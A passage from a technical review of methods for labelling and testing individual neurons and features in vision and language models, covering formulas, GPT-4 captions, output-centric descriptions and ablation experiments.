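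The output connections are a better clue to what unit 473 does. They lower the score for "contradiction" and slightly raise the scores for the other two labels. Mu and Andreas note that "sleeping" and "nobody" are the two words most strongly associated with contradiction in this dataset. The neuron may therefore respond when a pair shows no sign of contradiction, which is hard to state as a list of words.

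### What a list of words cannot express

A formula over words depends only on which words are present, so it has the same value for "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog". It also treats every synonym as a separate concept. NEIGHBORS is meant to help with this, but word vectors tend to place counterparts and opposites close together. The neighbours of "man" could easily include "woman", which would ruin a formula about gender.

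The overlap concepts also miss some relations between the sentences. The formula for unit 99 requires an overlap of more than 75%. In one of its example pairs, the premise describes a woman in a light blue jacket riding a bike, and the hypothesis is almost the same sentence without "light blue". The two sentences share only about half of their distinct words, so the formula is false for this pair. But nearly every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise, and the neuron may be detecting this, which none of the four concepts measures.

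Other neurons depend on the order or context of words. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A formula built from Mu and Andreas's concepts can express that a sentence contains both words, but not that one follows the other. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found a neuron in GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. A formula could list "colour", "lorry" and so on, but, like "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", it would leave the reader to guess what the words have in common.

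### Captions written by GPT-4

A caption can state all of these things directly. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 caption 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family. The neurons come from its 48 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure:

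1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from the model's training text through GPT-2 XL and record each neuron's activation on every token.
2. Take the five excerpts that contain the neuron's highest activations.
3. Give GPT-4 the tokens of these excerpts with their activations, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
4. Give a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, only this description and some new excerpts, and have it predict the activation on each token.
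5. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The simulator determines where a caption applies, as a concept mask does for a formula. If the caption is "four-digit years", the simulator should predict a high activation on "1959" and none on the words around it.

Most captions scored poorly. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the same work, reports that over 1,000 neurons had captions that scored at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons are "not very interesting". Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on randomly chosen neurons, with the cheaper GPT-3.5 as the simulator, and got an average correlation of 0.12.

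Lee and colleagues also tested simpler prompts. The best one showed each excerpt as ordinary text followed by a list of its most activating tokens. This format cut the prompt's length by more than half. With GPT-3.5 as the captioner, it raised the average score for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the choice of prompt made no significant difference.

Five of the paper's authors then rated captions without knowing which prompt had produced them. They gave GPT-4's captions about 4.4 out of 5 for neurons that Bills and colleagues had found relatively easy to explain. The average simulated correlation for neurons of this kind was only 0.23. The weaker simulator may explain some of the gap, but the gap also fits the general problem that captions look convincing beside a neuron's strongest activations.

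OpenAI lists several limits of its captions. A neuron may represent many concepts, or one that people have no word for. The captions also leave out the neuron's effect on the rest of the network. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops could be preparing the model to capitalise the next word, or counting sentences.

### Does the neuron fire on all and only the matching text?

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the best captions, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They treated each caption as a claim that its neuron fires on every string the caption covers and on nothing else.

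To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the caption and put each one into a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fires and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fits the caption. They checked the results by hand and removed ambiguous cases, which if anything should have raised the captions' scores.

The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50, with an F1 of 0.56. So the neurons failed to fire on about a third of the text that their captions cover, and half of the text on which they fired was not covered by their captions. Captions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's captions do contain information about their neurons. Captions about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a higher precision (0.78) than the rest (0.62).

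GPT-4's own scores did not predict which captions would do well (their correlation with F1 was −0.1). All the scores were between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation. They also came from top-and-random sampling, with only five top excerpts and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the caption "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts will contain it, so the caption will almost always get a perfect score.

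The recall errors had several causes. One neuron with the caption "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" responded about as strongly to big and major ones. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 captions for such errors, and at least 6 left out an opposite in this way. A neuron captioned "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", but not on days without "on" before them. It was probably responding to a grammatical pattern that the top excerpts happened to show with days. In most errors, however, the neuron fired on text that had no visible connection to the caption but formed a coherent concept of its own, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

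Grouping neurons by similar captions also helped little in detecting the concept the captions described. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect a caption's concept from the activations of 16 neurons with similar captions, and it reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons.

### Does the model use the neuron for that concept?

Huang and colleagues' second test replaces a neuron's activation with the one it has on a different input. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL should continue with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001".

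The test covered numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, expressions of time and plurals, with two tasks for each, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. GPT-2 XL could already do all the tasks. For each concept, Huang and colleagues ranked the neurons whose captions mention it by GPT-4's score and swapped the activations of a growing share of the ranked neurons. For comparison, they also swapped the activations of random neurons and of the neurons whose activations best followed the relevant tokens in the test sentences.

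On most tasks, editing neurons chosen by their captions changed the answer about as often as editing random ones. The neurons chosen by captions for numbers did somewhat better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen by their activations.

The captions only partly explain this failure. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer. Even in the first layer, where the effects were concentrated, it took the best fifth of the neurons to produce 80% of the layer's effect. If the model spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, a caption could describe perfectly when one of them fires and still fail this test. The first test is stronger evidence that the captions don't accurately describe when neurons fire.

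The results Huang and colleagues published in 2023 apply to one captioner and one model that was already old. Captioning models have since improved, but researchers have also changed what they label and what evidence they give the captioner.

### Adding a neuron's effect on the output

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue that a label should cover both what activates a neuron and what the neuron makes the model write. They studied neurons and sparse autoencoder features from four models in the GPT-2, Gemma and Llama families. One feature is active in text about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Only the two descriptions together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

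They describe the output side in two ways:

- **Vocabulary projection** multiplies the feature's vector by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
- **Token change** holds the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts. GPT-4o mini receives the tokens whose scores change the most.

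Both are much cheaper than searching a large body of text for activating examples.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on outputs. To test the inputs, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. To test the outputs, the researchers amplified the feature while the model containing it continued prompts such as "I think". A judge model then used the description to try to pick this text out from two other sets, written with different features amplified, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

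Descriptions from activating examples did better on the input test, and the other two methods did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Giving GPT-4o mini both kinds of evidence usually worked best. For the Gemma features, the combinations improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. In one exception, a captioning method that writes several descriptions and keeps the one with the best simulated activations still did best on the input test.

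The input test is lenient, because a description passes even if the difference in activation is tiny. The output descriptions can only cover what the model's tokens express, and a feature that tracks a word's position in the sentence has no obvious tokens to promote.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two were similar in 41 cases, complemented each other in 23, and had no clear relation in 13. In the other 23, the output description was more general. A caption based on inputs alone would therefore have been accurate but incomplete for many of these features.

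Output descriptions can also help with "dead" features, which never fire on the available text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote about 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 such features, based on the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. Among features from the residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and adds to, 62% fired on at least one of their prompts, compared with 9% of features from the feed-forward layers. With so many prompts per feature, a single activation is weak evidence about what the feature means, but it does show that the feature isn't dead.

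Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, adopted this approach in May 2025. It changed its version of Bills and colleagues' prompt so that the captioner also receives the tokens that the feature promotes most. The new prompt includes an instruction to leave out wording such as "phrases related to", which Huang and colleagues had criticised as vague.

### Several captions, and captioners trained for the job

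*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, attributes the mixed behaviour of neurons to superposition. A model encodes more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons, so a single neuron takes part in many concepts. Two common responses are to write several captions per neuron and to label sparse autoencoder features instead.

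*NeuronScope*, one of the systems described earlier that give a neuron several captions, states the first aim formally. It treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of groups, one per concept, and looks for the caption that best predicts, on new text, the activations in each group. The list of captions is in effect a formula that joins them with OR. It has the same weakness as a long formula, because adding a caption can only increase the share of the neuron's activity that the list covers. A fair test would also count the texts that fit any of the captions but don't activate the neuron.

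A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* provides an open-source pipeline for writing and scoring captions at this scale, with five new ways to score them. Even so, a captioner normally has to find and read activating text for every feature.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, avoid this by training a model to caption a feature from its vector alone. They insert the vector into the captioner's input as if it were a word and train the captioner to produce the feature's existing caption from Neuronpedia. They took the features from Llama-3.1-8B and held out 1,550 for testing. They also tested the captioner on Llama's whole activation at one token, a kind of vector it had not seen in training.

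| Captioner | Similarity to existing caption | Correlation, new features | Correlation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained and aligned | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Caption of the most similar training feature | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
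| Existing caption | 1.00 | 0.43 | – |

A judge model rated the similarity, and the correlations are between real and simulated activations. The trained captioner is not given any activating text, but its descriptions predict activations about as well as the captions it learned from. It needed only 0.8% of the training data to match the method that copies the caption of the most similar feature.

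Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence of "privileged access", meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can explain it. The advantage is clear for whole activations but small for new features, where a much larger model does equally well once the researchers align its internal vectors with the target's. Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, does as well as the target. Similar internal vectors therefore seem to matter more than being the same model.

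This returns to MILAN's approach of learning from existing descriptions and has a similar weakness. Neuronpedia's captions come mostly from top activations, so the captioner can learn their omissions as well as their style. The simulator had also been trained on Neuronpedia captions, and this training may favour new captions written in the same way.

### Rules for text since 2025

Little recent work seems to repeat Mu and Andreas's search on large language models, but researchers still write labels with fixed rules. Huang and colleagues had recommended this because English captions are ambiguous, and Boggust and colleagues did it with a notation called semantic regexes. They designed the notation after looking through thousands of features by hand. It can express some things that Mu and Andreas's concepts could not. For example, a label can require "don't" or "won't" followed by "stop", or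 restrict a word to a particular context.

These labels were about as accurate as English captions overall, even though the language model writing them had learned the notation from a short description and a few examples. They did better than captions written with Bills and colleagues' prompt on one measure for all three sets of features, and on three more measures for two of the sets. That comparison isn't quite even, because the captioner saw ten activating examples when it wrote a restricted label and only five when it used the older prompt.

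The notation also makes labels easier to compare. Boggust and colleagues use the parts of each label as a rough measure of how complex a feature is and track that complexity across a model's layers. With English captions, someone would first have to decide whether two differently worded descriptions mean the same thing.

Rules do less well in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which tests them on tokens that were not used to find them. For one group of 60 sparse autoencoder features, the rules had an average F1 of 0.35, and the study counted only 22% of the features as explained. This F1 can't be compared directly with the 0.56 for GPT-4's captions, because Huang and colleagues tested only the highest-scoring captions and used different kinds of text.

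The same study builds logical formulas from features instead of concepts. It takes the tokens on which two features are both active, writes a rule for them, and looks for the feature or combination that best matches the rule. The rule was usually much broader than the original set of tokens. In 24 of 37 cases, the best match was a third, much larger feature. A language model judged 23 of these features and rated 12 as unrelated in meaning. For one pair, the rule described the shared tokens as farming terms, but the best match was a feature for everyday German, French, Spanish and Portuguese nouns.

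## Testing a label by changing the input or the network

Scores based on a neuron's activations don't show how the network uses the neuron, so some researchers change the input or the network and compare the results. They can edit an input and record the neuron's response to test whether the label correctly describes what activates it, or ablate the neuron to test whether the network uses it. Experiments that edit the input and measure only the network's output are the hardest to interpret, because any edit changes the activations of many neurons at once.

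### Editing images and sentences by hand

Mu and Andreas edited inputs to test their formulas. They had labelled neurons just before the output, where each neuron has a weight for each class, and a large positive weight means that the neuron raises that class's score. They looked for neurons that contributed strongly to a class but whose formulas named something unrelated to it, or a shortcut. They then edited an input by hand to add or remove the thing named. They call the results "copy-paste" adversarial examples, and show four for the scene classifier:

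| Original scene | Edit | New prediction | With other sizes and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| swimming hole | water made blue | grotto | not tested |
| corridor | igloo pasted in | clean room | quite reliable |
| street | cradle pasted in | fire escape | less reliable |
| forest path | laundry machines pasted in | viaduct | sometimes another class, such as aqueduct |

The first edit targets the neuron labelled "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which contributes to the class "swimming hole". If the formula is right, blue water should activate the neuron less and lower that class's score. Choosing the edit required the formula, and predicting which class's score would fall required the weight. Someone who knew only that a neuron had a large weight for "clean room", for example, would be unlikely to think of pasting in an igloo.

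But the edit may have changed the prediction through neurons other than the chosen one. An igloo changes the activations of many neurons, some of which may also favour "clean room". Blue water changed the prediction to "grotto" in several other scene classifiers, whose neurons Mu and Andreas had not labelled. They attribute this to a bias in the training data that all the networks share. That is plausible, but it makes the neuron's part in the change less certain, because the bias could affect the output through several paths in the network. The igloo changed the prediction only in the network they had labelled.

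The cradle is probably meant to affect the neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". If so, the edit can't show whether that formula or "vertical rails" is the better label, because a cradle also has rails.

The four sentence examples come from the model that judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise:

| What the neuron's formula mainly detects | Edit | Right answer | Model's answer |
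|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" in the hypothesis | "The ladies are cooking" becomes "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
| words like "couch" in the hypothesis | "near a couch" added to the hypothesis | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
| "sitting" in the hypothesis | part of the premise deleted | contradiction → neutral | contradiction (unchanged) |
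| "inside" or "indoors" in the hypothesis | "station" replaced by "pool" in the premise | entailment → neutral | entailment (unchanged) |

Only the first two edits change the model's answer, even though the other two change the correct answer. The model would be expected to miss those two changes if it relied on a word in the hypothesis, which the edits leave unchanged. This result is weaker evidence about the neuron, because a model could overlook a small change in the premise for many other reasons.

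Eight hand-picked cases show that such edits are possible, but not how often they work. The paper doesn't say how many edits failed. A success rate would require something like this:

1. Choose neurons at random, and take the class to which each has the largest weight.
2. Paste an object named in the formula into many images of other classes, at a fixed size.
3. Count how often the prediction changes to the expected class.
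4. Repeat this with equally large objects that the formula doesn't name.
5. Ablate the neuron and repeat the original edits. If the prediction still changes, the neuron isn't needed for the effect.

Captions can suggest the same kind of edit. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes a neuron whose MILAN caption mentions both animals and vehicles. The neuron has large weights for the ImageNet classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When the researchers pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the classifier predicted "amphibian". This prediction was nearly right, because the full name of that ImageNet class is "amphibian, amphibious vehicle", but the researchers present it as a confusion between a vehicle and an animal. The paper shows this attack for one neuron and three photographs.

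### Are well-labelled neurons better neurons?

In the scene classifier, neurons with a higher IoU tended to be active when the classifier was accurate (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas found the opposite in the sentence model, where neurons that formulas described better tended to be active when the model was less accurate (a correlation of −0.60).

They attribute the change of sign to the concepts available to the search. For scenes, the concepts are things like toilets and bathtubs, which are good evidence that a room is a bathroom. For sentences, they are mostly single words, which can't show whether one sentence follows from another. So if a rule about words describes a neuron well, the neuron is probably a shortcut. In the sentence model, the negative correlation was clearest with short formulas, which can express only the crudest rules. A high IoU means that the neuron resembles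 something on the list of concepts, which is a good sign only if those concepts are useful for the task.

The shortcut explanation is incomplete because the sentence pairs came from the same collection as the training data, where "nobody" does tend to go with contradiction, so a shortcut should often give the right answer. Some of the neurons may simply fire on harder pairs. The same doubt applies to the scene classifier. If bathrooms are easy to recognise, a neuron that fires on sinks will be active when the network is accurate, whether or not it contributes to that accuracy.

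Both correlations come from an unaltered network, so they can't settle this. Ablating neurons with high and low IoU in the same layer would be a better test. Mu and Andreas leave open the related question of whether pruning a network tends to remove the neurons with low scores. A high IoU may not mean that ablating a neuron has a large effect. Class selectivity measures how strongly a neuron prefers one class, and *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) cites earlier findings that it poorly predicts the effect of ablating a neuron. The paper also cites findings that encouraging selectivity during training can make a network generalise worse.

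### Deleting neurons whose captions mention text

The most practical test of captions so far used them to repair a classifier. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes, with 1,000 images per class, and wrote the class name in the top-left corner of half the images. Each of the 1,000 test images had a random class name there, usually the wrong one. The classifier classified 58.8% of these correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without the misleading names.

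They then used MILAN's captions to find neurons that might be responsible:

1. Caption 1,024 neurons, and keep those whose captions contain "text", "word" or "letter". There were 300.
2. Ablate each of the 300 separately, and measure how much accuracy falls on held-out images like those used in training.
3. Starting with the neurons that matter least, ablate them one after another without restoring any.

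Deleting 13 neurons raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, to 63.7%, recovering a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong names. As a control, Hernandez and colleagues ranked all 1,024 neurons by the same measure and deleted them in that order, which raised accuracy by less than one point. About four points of the gain therefore came from the captions' information about which neurons to remove, rather than from removing unimportant neurons in general.

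The 4.9-point gain is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose how many neurons to delete using the misleading images themselves, which someone repairing a real classifier usually wouldn't have. When they used only ordinary held-out images to decide when to stop, they deleted eight neurons and gained 3.1 points, or 31 more correct answers out of 1,000. This result comes from one trained classifier.

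The order of deletion may have limited the gain. Half of the held-out images had the correct name written on them, so ablating a neuron that detects these names well should lower accuracy. Such a neuron therefore counts as important and is deleted late, although neurons of this kind mislead the classifier on the test images.

The control also leaves open whether captions are needed. Hernandez and colleagues had written the names on the images themselves, so they could have looked for neurons that respond more strongly when a name is present. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) takes this approach. It splits the training images by whether they contain a misleading cue, finds the sparse autoencoder features that are more active on one group, and sets them to zero, all without text labels. A formula search could also have found the text neurons, since a mask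 for writing in a known corner is easy to make.

Captions have the advantage when nobody knows what the shortcut is. Most people would be suspicious if 300 of 1,024 captions mentioned text. But they would still need to know how many such captions a classifier trained without the written names gets, because many photographs contain signs and packaging. Hernandez and colleagues don't report this number.

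### Looking for faces in models trained on blurred faces

In another experiment, Hernandez and colleagues used captions to audit models without changing them. They tested whether models trained on ImageNet pictures with faces blurred for privacy still develop neurons for faces. The audit covered 12 such models and the same neurons in versions trained on ordinary ImageNet. The researchers used only unblurred pictures and inspected every neuron whose caption contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth".

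The models trained on blurred images had 142 face neurons, compared with 213 in the ordinary models, so blurring reduced the number by a third. Some of the remaining neurons seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces, though they also responded to others.

The true numbers are probably higher, since the researchers inspected only neurons whose captions mentioned faces. The comparison could also be biased if blurring makes face neurons less distinct, so that MILAN more often describes them as responding to "people" or "animals".

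It is also unclear how the 142 neurons came to respond to human faces. ImageNet contains many dogs and other animals, whose faces presumably stay sharp, so a neuron could learn to respond to animal faces and then respond to human ones too. The audit included no ablation, so it shows that these models can respond to faces, but not that they use faces to classify images.

### Ablating neurons by the grammar of their captions

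Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a caption predicts how much a neuron matters. They captioned the neurons of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and ranked them in seven ways. Four rankings counted the nouns, verbs, adjectives or prepositions in the caption. The other three used the caption's length, its grammatical complexity and how much its words differed in meaning. For each ranking, they ablated the neurons in order, 2% at a time, and measured the classifier's accuracy after each step. They compared the results with those from five random orders.

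When they removed neurons with many adjectives or prepositions in their captions first, accuracy fell much faster than in the random orders. It fell more slowly when they started with neurons whose captions combined very different words, such as "dog faces and cupcakes". They conclude that neurons for attributes and spatial relations are relatively important, and neurons for dissimilar things less so.

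Layer depth is another possible explanation. Neurons with many adjectives in their captions are most common in early layers, and neurons whose captions contain very different words are most common in late layers. In descriptions written by people, adjectives also make up more of the words for the first layer of an AlexNet (24%) than for the last (10%). Damage to an early layer affects everything after it, and early layers are small. If MILAN captioned the same 1,024 neurons as in the text experiment, each step removed about 20 of them. A random step would remove about one of the 64 neurons in the first layer, while a ranking that favoured this layer could remove nearly a third of the 64. A fairer control would remove as many random neurons from each layer as the ranking does.

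This experiment doesn't test whether the captions are true either. "Red lines" and "blue lines" each contain one adjective, so a caption with the wrong colour would leave the neuron's place in the ranking unchanged.

### Tests of image labels from 2026

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks labels on generated pictures, as CoSy does, by counting how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. One neuron had two candidate labels, both based on its top images. Pictures of a curly, dense coat passed the threshold 98% of the time, but pictures of small round beards passed only 26% of the time, so the second label is probably wrong.

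For ResNet-50, the average rate was 45.0% for Network Dissection's labels, 46.1% for MILAN's, 51.5% for Describe-and-Dissect's and 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect's. The rate for ordinary images is 1% by construction, so all of these labels seem to capture something about their neurons. Pictures generated from other neurons' labels would be a better baseline, because generated pictures may be unusually clear examples of whatever they show. The comparison includes no formulas with logical operators.

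Ji and colleagues report 86.3% for their own method, but part of this lead arises because the method skips neurons without a clear preference and discards labels that score below average on this same test. When it kept those labels, it scored 72.9%. The test also works less well when the image generator has had little training on the kind of picture involved. The method scored 75.5% on a classifier of satellite images, compared with 84.4% on a scene classifier.

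Generating pictures of a concept shows whether it is enough to activate the neuron. *LINE* describes the opposite test, in which an image-editing model removes the labelled object from a photograph and leaves the rest unchanged. Removing a volcano reduced the activation of the neuron labelled "volcano" to almost nothing, and removing a steam train did the same for the neuron labelled "steam train". These are single examples, and in others the editor left the object in place or introduced visible flaws. If the activation stays high, the label may be wrong or the edit may have failed. Removing a different object of the same size would show whether the neuron responds specifically to the labelled object.

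Even a clean edit to an image may not remove a concept from the network's internal representations. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) replaced the pixels that showed concepts such as the sea and freight in pictures of ships. Across all the paper's tests, 96% of the edited images kept their original class. The concepts were still present in the models' internal representations, probably because the models inferred them from the rest of the picture. An unchanged prediction after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept. Researchers should check that the neuron's activation has changed before interpreting the output.

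Ablating the neuron avoids this problem. Ji and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 neuron that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Removing it lowered accuracy mainly on cat classes. This is good evidence that the classifier uses the neuron to recognise cats, with the other classes serving as a control. As with the ski-resort neurons, though, the ablation doesn't show what the neuron contributes, because removing a neuron that responds to whiskers could have given the same result.

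*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* uses stronger controls to study a vision network that reconstructs images degraded by speckle, a grainy kind of noise. It identified 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, restored only these to see how much of the damage this would undo, and compared them with six control sets of neurons. Restoring the selective neurons did not improve the reconstruction. The label "responds to speckle" was accurate, but it was a poor guide to which neurons to repair.

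### Why a missing label does not show a missing feature

A network may represent faces even if none of its neurons' labels mention them. The annotations may lack the concept, the captioner may have missed it, or a neuron may respond to it only at activations the method discards.

Some neurons respond to the absence of something. *What is Missing?* (2026) tested this by inserting the missing concept into images. In an artificial dataset, the average activation fell from 0.22 to −0.11, and in a collection of skin images it fell from −0.06 to −0.73. A captioner given only the neuron's top images cannot identify what they all lack. A formula can express an absence with NOT, but the IoU of an exclusion on its own is usually too low for the search to keep it, as with "NOT blue".

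Labels for single neurons also work poorly for a concept that a network spreads over many neurons. Suppose a concept is present at 5% of locations and raises the activation of each of 100 neurons by 0.3 standard deviations, and the neurons otherwise vary independently. With the usual threshold, each neuron fires at about 1.1% of the concept's locations, compared with 0.5% of all locations. The concept's IoU with any one neuron is about 0.01, so a formula search would almost certainly return a different label. Only about one in nine of each neuron's active locations shows the concept, so it would appear in one or two of 15 images shown to a captioner.

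Yet the next layer could easily detect this concept by adding up the 100 activations. The mean sums for locations with and without the concept differ by three standard deviations, so a cut-off halfway between them would classify 93% of each group correctly. Ablating one neuron would barely change this accuracy, so testing neurons one at a time would also miss the concept.

A classifier trained on the activity of the whole layer could find a concept that no single neuron matches. But the classifier may also detect information that the network never uses, and researchers disagree about how complex it should be. Mu and Andreas see this as a reason to study single neurons despite their limits. A neuron that matches a concept is evidence that the network keeps that concept separate from others.

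Neurons found for a concept may also be only part of how the network represents it. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) identified 14 neurons for "dog" in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model could still draw dogs with all 14 switched off. Switching off 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style but also affected unrelated concepts, presumably because the same neurons help represent them. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-2 XL.
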